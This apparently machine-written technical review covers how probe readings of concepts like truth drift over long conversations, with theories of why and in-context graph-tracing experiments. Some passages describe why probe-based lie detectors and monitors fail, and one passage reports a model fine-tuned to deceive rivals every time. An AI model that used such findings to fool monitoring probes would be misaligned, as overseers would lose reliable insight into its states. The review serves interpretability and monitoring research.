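# Drift of concept representations over long contexts and multi-turn conversations

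## Concept directions, probes and the ways a reading can change

Drift of concept representations is a change in what researchers read from a language model's internal state about a concept, such as truth, as a prompt or conversation grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a direction in Google's open model Gemma 3 that cleanly separated true from false answers at the start of a conversation (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). Three turns later, after a user had announced an "opposite day" and the model's scripted replies had given two wrong answers, the same direction ranked false answers above true ones.

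Researchers have proposed using these readings to detect lies and monitor deployed models, so a reversal matters. But several quite different events inside the model could cause one, and some have little to do with truth.

### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's running vector, called the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Part of each update comes from attention, in which the layer compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and uses the comparisons to weight the information it adds from them. Information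 moves only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at the end of a question can depend on every word before it, including a conversation from thousands of tokens back. For this reason, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reads the hidden state at a statement's final token, which can carry information from the whole input.

The same sentence therefore gets different hidden states in different contexts, even if the context isn't useful. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), adding padding of the same length as a real prompt was enough to move the hidden states and make existing probes less accurate. So movement by itself is weak evidence that a concept has changed.

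### Probes and their scores

A linear probe is a classifier that gives a hidden state *h* the score

s = w·h + b

where *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and w·h is the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A truth probe labels an item true if *s* is above zero. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out, such a probe registers only movement along *w*. A hidden state can travel any distance at right angles to *w* without changing its score.

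Researchers fit *w* and *b* on labelled examples, usually in one of two ways. The simpler method, the difference of class means, sets *w* to the average hidden state of the true items minus that of the false ones, and chooses *b* so that the boundary falls halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression converts each score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The two methods can give different directions. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tends to tilt *w* away from that feature, which helps classify the examples but leaves *w* somewhat off the direction along which truth varies.

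In a toy example with two coordinates, let w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Half the items are true and lie at (2, 0), and the other half are false and lie at (−2, 0). True items score 2 and false items score −2, so the probe classifies every item correctly.

Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUROC). Accuracy is the share of items on the correct side of a fixed threshold, here zero. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half, so it does not depend on the threshold. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

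The other choice is which probe to use once the context has changed. A frozen probe keeps the *w* and *b* from its original setting, usually short prompts, while a refitted probe is trained from scratch on hidden states from the new setting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses both on models whose truth direction had rotated during further training. Scoring each model with its own probe accounts for this rotation. Scoring both models with the original probe, a "fixed ruler", misses any truth signal that has rotated away from the original direction, so any remaining difference is movement along that direction.

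### Early work on truth directions

Much of this method goes back to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote simple statements from fixed templates (a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English one, one number is larger than another) and recorded the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement. The hidden states for true and false statements separated along a line. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified the translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. When Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along this line, the models' own true/false answers changed too.

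They also tested whether the probes merely separated plausible text from implausible text. Probes fitted to plausibility did worse than chance on statements where truth and plausibility differ, such as negated ones. The experiments could not rule out that the probes had found a direction for "commonly believed" rather than "true", since all the statements were uncontroversial.

Even in these tidy data, a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model separated statements about cities along one axis and their negations along a nearly perpendicular one. The two axes lined up only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found a stronger effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe trained on affirmative statements scored an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but worked properly from the middle layers on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negation depends more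 on the model than on the type of probe.

Context can also distort a probe's reading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) measured how a statement's position along the probe's direction changed when other sentences came before it. Relevant premises moved it, as they should, but irrelevant sentences also moved it considerably.

### Offset shift

Suppose a long context adds (3, 0) to every hidden state in the toy case. True items now sit at (5, 0) and false items at (1, 0), so their scores are 5 and 1. The probe labels everything true, and its accuracy falls to 50%. Its AUC is still 1 because every true item outscores every false one. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 restores accuracy to 100%. If the context had added (0, 3) instead, the scores would not have changed.

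Real contexts produce large shifts that are shared across examples. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* finds that most of the displacement in the early layers it examines is the same for every example, with padding as well as with useful prompts. In later layers, a part that differs between examples becomes more complex. The shared part changes a probe's score only to the extent that it lies along *w*.

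Other kinds of change can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted probes on medical answers in textbook style and applied them to the same facts as a patient, a clinician's notes or an internet user might put them. AUC fell by about 0.1 on average, and the best cutoff for one model, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Both an offset and a stretching of the scores could contribute to this variation. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts fixed and updated the model. False alarms at one frozen threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by at most 0.0058.

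### Rotation

If every point in the toy case is rotated by 90 degrees, true items land at (0, 2) and false items at (0, −2). The frozen probe now gives every item a score of 0, so its AUC is 0.5. A refitted probe finds the direction (0, 1) and again separates true from false items perfectly. The model still represents the distinction, but along a direction that the frozen probe doesn't measure.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such angles in four models. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state for a false completion from the hidden state for a true one, both with and without a supporting document in the prompt, and compared the two difference vectors. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike in the middle layers, though the angle never reached zero. Documents that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned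 the vectors further than documents that agreed with it. Adding context usually increased the distance between true and false, so the distinction did not generally weaken as the vectors turned. However, the angles were measured for each statement and then averaged, so some of the turning may be specific to individual statements rather than a change in the direction they share.

An angle also overstates the harm to a frozen probe. After a turn of 30 degrees, the toy scores are about 1.73 and −1.73, so the probe still separates the two classes. Tsatsos found this in practice when comparing base models with successors trained from them. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC of a frozen probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. On one group of successors, frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes,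 while rotation alone would have left 82% to 86%.

### Reassignment

In the third case, the direction stays the same, but an item moves to the other side of the probe's boundary. For example, with ten true and ten false items, a conversation might move a single false claim from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). The probe is now wrong about the claim the conversation was about, but accuracy and AUC over all twenty items fall only to 0.95, a drop that could easily be mistaken for noise.

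Refitting does not help here because the false claim's representation coincides with those of the true ones. A real model has thousands of coordinates, so a refitted probe may find another direction that still separates the claim from the true ones. That would show that the information survives, but not that the claim kept its position on the old direction. The better test is to score items on the topic of the conversation separately from unrelated ones. Lampinen and colleagues did this in longer role-play dialogues and found that the ranking reversed for questions on the topic but roughly held for general science questions.

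Mixtures are possible. In one of those dialogues the scores of all answers also drifted towards "false", an offset on top of the reversal.

### Proxy reading

The probe may never have measured truth. Suppose we change the toy case so that the first coordinate represents what the assistant would say and the second represents truth, with true items at (2, 1) and false items at (−2, −1). On short prompts the assistant affirms what is true, so the two coordinates agree and w = (1, 0) looks like a flawless truth probe.

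Then a user asks for wrong answers. True items move to (−2, 1) and false items to (2, −1). The frozen probe scores them −2 and 2, an AUC of 0, although their truth coordinates have not changed. A probe refitted to the new difference of means works perfectly, but its direction has turned by about 127 degrees, from (4, 2) to (−4, 2). Someone who knew only these two facts would report a rotation. Fitting on both situations together gives the difference (0, 2), which lies along the truth coordinate alone.

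*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem in a real model. A prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally prompts could be reading either one. On a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals every time, the ally-only probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival prompts. Probes fitted on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. They also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the gain came from breaking the correlation.

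Jayabahu then tested how much the choice between frozen and refitted probes matters. Across 14 variants of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted on allies for each variant had AUCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the worst variant, both probes scored perfectly on allies. But when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

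The same doubt applies to the opposite-day reversal. Lampinen and colleagues thought it plausible that their first direction tracked which behaviour the model treated as correct, and they added opposite-day examples to the fitting data for their later experiments.

### A change in behaviour alone

A model's answers can also change while its representation of the concept stays in place. In the toy case, the points remain at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the probe still scores them 2 and −2, but the output differs. The deceptive Gemma model comes close to this case. It gave every rival a false answer, yet the probe could still read the bit perfectly. However, the bit appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input rather than something the model had concluded. A study that records only what a model writes cannot distinguish this case from the other four, and being able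 to read information from a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it.

The table gives the expected result of each test when only one kind of change is present. The refit uses unrelated items from the new context. The last test uses short prompts on which the concept and the suspected proxy disagree, then freezes the probe.

| Test | Offset shift | Rotation | Reassignment | Proxy reading |
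|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with AUC (frozen probe) | Accuracy falls, AUC holds | AUC falls if the turn is large | Both fall, in proportion to the items that moved | Both fall once the correlation breaks |
| Refit the probe | Same direction, new threshold | New direction, which works | Same direction; moved items still wrong | May work, and so imitate rotation |
| Compare on-topic with unrelated items | Both shift | Both fail | Only on-topic items fail | Fails wherever the proxy changed |
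| Break the suspected correlation | Threshold still wrong | Frozen probe still fails | Moved items still wrong | Probe works again |

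## Theories of why context moves hidden states

Two things change hidden states as a context grows. First, early text competes for attention with a growing amount of later text, so its effect weakens. This can return a probe's score roughly to its baseline, the score it would have had without the early text. Second, later text adds evidence about what kind of speaker or document the model is continuing. As this evidence accumulates, it can push the score past the baseline, in the opposite direction from the early text's effect.

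### Dilution

When a layer processes a token, it gives each visible token *j* a match score *s_j*, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into attention weights:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Here *n* is the number of visible tokens. The weights always sum to 1, so the weight on each new token leaves less for the others. If all the logits are equal, each token gets 1/n, and a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* more gets P/(P + t), which is close to P/t once *t* is much larger than *P*. A 200-token instruction then gets 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token context.

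Real attention can favor the instruction, but this raises its share above the uniform level only by a limited factor. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most Δ, no token in a context of n tokens can receive more than e^Δ/n of the attention. With Δ = 2, a 200-token instruction could receive at most 7.4% of the attention at 20,000 tokens, and this limit falls as the context grows.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, extends this argument from attention to hidden states. The name comes from physics, where a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Take two different prompts, follow them with exactly the same continuation, and compare the hidden states at each continuation token. Any difference must come from the prompts. The theorem states that after *t* tokens the difference at the final layer is at most

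C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the model but not on *P* or *t*. The division by *t* eventually outweighs the logarithms, so the difference shrinks towards zero.

The logarithms arise because the prompt can also influence later tokens indirectly. A token can attend to the prompt itself or to an earlier continuation token that has already absorbed something from the prompt. Xiang calls this indirect route relay. The first layer has only the direct route, because the continuation tokens start out identical. Each further layer allows another round of relay, which adds at most one factor of ln t.

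The proof requires that each layer normalises its input before attention (as most current models do), that the logits stay within fixed limits, and that the vectors entering normalisation never get close to zero. Xiang checked the last condition on sample texts but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, or schemes that scale up the logits as the context grows.

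A bigger limitation is the size of the constant. In the trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, the typical spread of logits in layers 1 to 3 was 17 to 18. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the upper bound on a 200-token prompt's share of attention drops below 100% only after almost five billion tokens. The theorem therefore describes where hidden states end up eventually, but it is almost no help in predicting them in a conversation of realistic length.

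The evidence for ordinary lengths therefore comes from measurement. Xiang tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 2,000 tokens of continuation and found that the prompt's trace fell roughly as a power of *t*. Beyond the first layers, the exponent in trained models was about 0.55 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as much text cuts the trace to about a quarter. Untrained networks of the same design had exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the trace fade faster. In Pythia-160m, prompts that were unrelated sentences left a larger trace than prompts that differed by one word, but both traces faded equally quickly.

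All of this holds for a fixed continuation. When a model writes its own text, the prompt shapes the early words and those words shape the later ones. After 512 generated tokens, a classifier given only a short window of the text still identified the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time, though it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. In the same way, an instruction could keep affecting a conversation after its direct effect on the hidden states has faded.

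Attention weights are a poor measure of this fading, although earlier work on system prompts attributed instruction drift to decaying attention. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay carried 73% to 97% of the late difference from the second layer onwards, and attention to the prompt does not measure relay. In trained models, attention weights overstate the prompt's influence because the models develop attention sinks, such as the first token or a punctuation mark, which receive a lot of attention but carry almost no information about the prompt's content.

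Xiang also cancelled the dilution to test whether it causes the fading. Xiang added ln((q + 1)/P) to the attention logits between each later token, at position *q*, and the prompt tokens. This boost grows at the rate needed to keep the prompt's share steady under uniform attention. In the deepest layer measured, the exponent fell from 0.35 to 0.06 in untrained Pythia-160m and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained model. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation, and the trained model's exponent fell only to 0.53.

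In the trained model, tuning the attention boost separately for each head brought the exponent to about zero, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 140%, so the altered model was no longer working normally. Extra attention to the prompt would also probably strengthen the prompt's trace regardless of why it had faded, so the trained model's result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The untrained model's result is more convincing, because attention there is nearly uniform and the boost the theory prescribes almost stops the fading.

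### Accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a context as evidence about a hidden concept, such as whether the assistant has a psychopathic personality. If the probability of the concept is *p*, its log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds to the log odds. Their formula is

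log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The prior *b* is the starting value, *N* is the number of examples in the context, γ sets how much they count, and α discounts later ones. Steering with strength *m* adds *a·m*, which does not depend on the context, so it has the same effect as changing the prior *b*.

Suppose the log odds start at −6, each turn adds 1.5, and there is no discount or steering.

| Turns | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
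|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −6 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 4.7% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

The sum grew by the same amount every turn, but someone who saw only the replies would notice almost nothing for two turns and then a change of character between the third and the fifth. With a discount of α = 0.5, the log odds would reach zero after 16 turns instead of four. Steering that added 3 to the log odds would reduce this to four turns, or to two without the discount.

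To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" in the context of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a yes or no answer that fitted a persona. The five personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They then varied the steering strength and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and its predictions of the crossing point had a correlation of 0.97.

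A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit most smooth S-shaped curves, so the correlations alone are not strong evidence for Bayesian reasoning. The formula also predicts how far steering should shift the whole curve sideways. This is a stricter test, and the results support the prediction. But the formula was fitted to the probabilities of answers, averaged over many contexts, not to probe readings. If hidden states hold the running sum, a probe could reveal steady movement well before the replies change, though the experiment does not test this.

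Some of the assumptions also fail in practice. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance instead of making them more in character. The steering direction was also unstable. When Bigelow and colleagues recalculated it with examples already in the context, its similarity to the original direction dropped sharply after a single example. At equal length, the recalculated directions also had weaker effects. Finally, the formula takes the discount α from earlier measurements without explaining it. Dilution might be part of the reason for the discount, because attention is split among more examples as the context grows.

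### Why false statements should affect later ones

The Bayesian account could apply to any concept, but it does not explain why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Representing whether the preceding text is true or false would then help a model predict the next words. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

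They looked for this pattern in a corpus of news articles in which annotators had labelled events as real or not. The annotators labelled about 2.1% of mentions certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only weak support, because the labels concern whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as a false mention.

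A small experiment shows that the pattern could be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The networks memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the networks began to assign the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was false.

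The mechanism compares the attribute that the network retrieves for a subject with the one that appears in the text. If they match, their contributions largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales the vector, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. It also makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair. A pair is "true" here only in the sense that the attribute usually follows the subject in the training data, so the theory leaves open whether truth probes detect truth or common belief.

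In these networks, the hidden state at the second subject shows whether the *first* pair was true. A truth probe applied late in a real conversation might similarly pick up the truthfulness of both the statement and the surrounding text. After a run of false statements, this would shift every score towards "false" rather than reverse the scores.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on factual sentences about which languages people speak. When the text began with two false sentences rather than true ones, the correct final word was about 4.6 times less likely. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states tended to raise that word's probability again. The drop fits the theory, but the false sentences may also have served as examples of a task, completing sentences wrongly, which the model then continued.

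### Tools that assume nothing changes

If evidence builds up through a text, late hidden states should differ systematically from early ones. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, cannot properly account for this change. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed list learned from many texts. Its training objective treats each token separately, which the paper shows amounts to assuming that the features at each token are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, about as many features should be active at token 10 as at token 1,000.

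Measurements in two language models contradict both assumptions. The hidden states' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent values needed to describe them, rose steadily with position in the text. The states of the previous 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variation in a hidden state. Lubana and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time can assign different features to two almost identical hidden states. Someone tracking features through a conversation could mistake this switching for a change in the model, or miss a slow change spread over many features.

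Lubana and colleagues' alternative splits each hidden state into a part that earlier tokens predict and a remainder. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly, while the features of ordinary autoencoders changed abruptly. The method still assumes that the remainders are independent of each other, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

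The criticism applies only partly to linear probes. Fitting a probe does not require independent tokens, but using a frozen probe assumes that the same *w* and *b* work for late tokens as well as early ones. A rising dimension does not prove that this assumption fails, because the new information could be orthogonal to *w*.

### Where the predictions differ

Neutral text best distinguishes dilution from accumulation. If 10,000 tokens of irrelevant filler follow an instruction, dilution predicts that the instruction's effect will fade, while the Bayesian formula predicts no change in the log odds because filler adds no examples. A few turns of strongly slanted examples should change the log odds a lot and cause almost no dilution. Dilution cannot explain the opposite-day reversal, which took only three turns and followed the user's instruction.

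In the role-play dialogues, only questions on the topic of conversation reversed. Neither dilution nor a single signal for "this text is false" fits this pattern, because dilution weakens early text regardless of topic and the signal would affect every later statement. A Bayesian account can fit it by using a narrower concept, such as "this assistant is conscious". But the formula doesn't specify how to choose the concept, so the account explains the pattern only after the fact.

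Two other results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings depend on who is speaking. When the researchers replayed an argument between two language models about whether the models were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. A single running total would not swing like this, but a separate total for each speaker could. Science-fiction stories full of false statements moved the readings much less than conversations did, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on false statements appearing together.

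In a long session, dilution and accumulation could also reinforce each other. Suppose the log odds start at −6, with −2 from training and −4 from a system prompt that forbids the persona. If dilution halved the system prompt's contribution, the log odds would start from −4 and cross zero during the third turn instead of reaching it after the fourth. The Bayesian formula keeps *b* constant, so it would predict the change too late.

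## Experiments with artificial structures learned from the prompt

Ordinary conversations are poor tests of these theories because nobody knows exactly what structure a conversation should produce in a model's hidden states. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a structure, putting it in the prompt and looking for it in the hidden states. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, did this with a task called in-context graph tracing, which several later studies have reused.

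### The graph-tracing task

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. Park and colleagues built one by placing 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid and joining each word to the words directly beside, above and below it. They then generated a random walk by starting at one word, repeatedly moving to a randomly chosen neighbour, and listing every word along the way. The prompt contained only this list, in which consecutive words are always neighbours, with no description of the grid or instructions for the model. They also tried a honeycomb of 30 words and a ring of 10. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

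The model predicts the next word at every point in the list, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to valid neighbours. Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the averages along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map of the words.

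The map looked nothing like the graph when the model had little context, but with enough context the map at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B became a recognisable grid or ring. The words' ordinary meanings still affected the map in earlier layers. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other in layer 26, as they were in the graph. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) likewise found that hidden states reorganised over a session mainly in the higher layers.

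The amount of context needed varies a lot. A word on the 4 × 4 grid has three neighbours on average, so random guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%. Arditi (2026) repeated the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, and accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 tokens. Park and colleagues found that accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and that the faster phase began later on larger graphs. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, OLMo 2 and three sizes of Gemma 3. The hidden states matched the grid best after 100 to 1,550 tokens, depending on the model, grid size and prompt format.

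### Words that already have an order

Earlier research had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days onto a new ring, so that days that don't follow each other in the real week became neighbours. The model's predictions followed the real week at first. They soon stopped doing so, and with more examples they followed the new order.

At layer 21, the hidden states still showed the real order of the week in their first two principal components, while the new ring learned from the context appeared in the third and fourth. The model's answers followed the new ring, even though it accounted for less of the variation. A frozen probe for the real order might therefore have found little change while the model's behaviour changed completely.

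### Dirichlet energy

A map can look like a grid to someone who hopes to see one, so Park and colleagues also measured how closely the hidden states fitted the graph. Dirichlet energy is the sum, over all edges, of the squared distance between the two neighbours' vectors:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over every edge joining words i and j

(Their formula counts each edge twice, which doubles every value but leaves comparisons unchanged.) For example, four words on a ring, with edges AB, BC, CD and DA, can be placed at the corners of a square with side 2. In ring order, every edge is a side of the square, so the energy is 4 × 2² = 16. If C and D swap places, BC and DA become diagonals with squared length 8, and the energy rises to 4 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 24.

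The energy also falls if the whole square shrinks, and it is 0 if all four words sit at the same point, so low energy alone doesn't show that the arrangement matches the ring. Lepori and colleagues correct for this by dividing the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, joined by an edge or not. In the example, that sum is 32, so the two arrangements score 0.5 and 0.75. Resizing the square doesn't change these scores. Four of the six pairs are edges, so an arrangement unrelated to the ring would score 0.67 on average.

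In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues proposed that the model finds the structure through something like energy minimisation, then uses it to predict. They proved that vectors that minimise the energy without collapsing have a predictable map. The model's principal components matched this prediction closely for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), and less closely for the honeycomb, at about 0.75. But the fit and the timing would look much the same if some other process produced both the map and the correct answers.

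### Copying and neighbour mixing

Arditi argues that copying is such a process. Attention heads are units that each carry out their own attention step within a layer, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had described some that complete repeated sequences. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, these heads make "bird" more likely after the next "apple". In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

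Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state. Induction heads use that information to find the tokens that came after earlier appearances of the current word. When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads instead lowered it to about 30%, while switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 85%. Only switching off the previous-token heads broke up the map. It remained when the induction heads were off, so a model can have the grid in its hidden states and still do badly at the task.

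This suggests that the map might arise because previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Over many appearances, the word's average hidden state becomes a mix of its own representation and those of its neighbours.

Adding neighbours' vectors is enough to arrange the ring of four words as a square. Suppose A, B, C and D start as perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that every pair is at a squared distance of 2. Each word then has the average of its two neighbours added to it: A becomes A + (B + D)/2, B becomes B + (A + C)/2, and so on. The squared distance between neighbours falls to 1 while opposite words stay at 2, so the words form a square in ring order. The normalised energy drops from 0.67 to 0.5. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers and got a clear 4 × 4 grid after one round.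 The real hidden states also fitted this account. For example, those for "math" directly after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

Arditi acknowledges that a single round of mixing doesn't explain why the map takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers an earlier theory that may help. As the context grows, the hidden states for each word settle towards a single vector, and every layer averages those vectors over neighbours again. This repeated averaging cancels out differences that flip back and forth between neighbours, so the differences that remain are those that change gradually across the graph. The theory would explain why the words' original meanings fade and why the energy falls without reaching zero. However, the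 proof assumes certain attention patterns instead of deriving them, and those patterns account for a little over 70% of the attention connections in real models.

Experiments that alter the map suggest that it is more than a by-product. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that held most of the map across ten walks, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Park and colleagues had earlier shifted the last word's hidden state to another word's position on the grid map, which raised the probability of that other word's neighbours from 0.16 to 0.55.

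Both results show that these directions affect the output, but neither rules out copying. A word's position on the map also helps identify the word, and a copying circuit depends on identifying the word to be matched. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may simply make the model treat it as "sand". Ransome's control is also easy to pass, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between words.

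Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the explanations by interleaving walks over a grid and a ring that shared the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, they found both shapes in Llama's hidden states, in separate perpendicular sets of directions, whereas they expected copying to produce a single blend. The directions were bound to be perpendicular, though, because principal components always are. In prompts where the ring had its own words, the normalised energy rose slightly instead of falling, from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens.

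They also took a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and transplanted the final hidden state from the first into the second. At layer 26, this carried over 86% of the preference for grid neighbours. By layer 30, the transplant produced a clear preference even for grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and the grid has only 24 edges, so each edge had appeared almost 60 times on average. The transplant could have carried over an answer that copying had already produced.

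Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering test is more convincing. They subtracted the average hidden state in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts. Adding the difference to new ring prompts recovered 45% of the preference for grid neighbours, compared with 2% for a random direction of the same length and about zero for a direction computed with shuffled labels. So the hidden states seem to carry some general signal about which graph is in use. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel.

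The best test of exact copying uses word pairs that never appeared in the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, built a 4 × 4 grid in which each node stood for four similar words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of a walk through the grid, the prompt showed one of the node's words at random, but certain pairs of words from neighbouring nodes never appeared next to each other. After about 2,000 tokens, Gemma 2 27B still favoured these missing pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs that had appeared. Copying exact pairs can't produce this result, but a looser form of copying that treats similar words as interchangeable could, because the words at each node were related in meaning.

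### Forming a structure and using it

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model can use the structure once it has formed. In their first test, they put the same kind of walk either in the model's own half-written reply, which the model continued, or in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The second format adds only a few tokens between the walk and the answer. The hidden states matched the graph about equally well in both formats, if anything slightly better in the second. Yet the models reliably chose a valid neighbour only when continuing their own reply, and extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not eliminate the difference.

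In their second test, adaptive world modelling, the researchers followed the walk with a few examples of a rule, such as "map each word to the word two rows below it", and then asked the models to apply it to a new word. The open models did best on the 4 × 4 grid, reaching about 40%. For rules that moved one row, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. When the researchers put each word's coordinates in the prompt instead, some models passed 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

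The words' hidden states also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing could account for this, since the word before each example word is no longer one of its neighbours. Whatever the reason, the map seems to depend partly on the stretch of text that produced it, since it weakened within the same prompt once the format changed.

Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. The reasoning models' hidden states were not available, so these results cover only behaviour.

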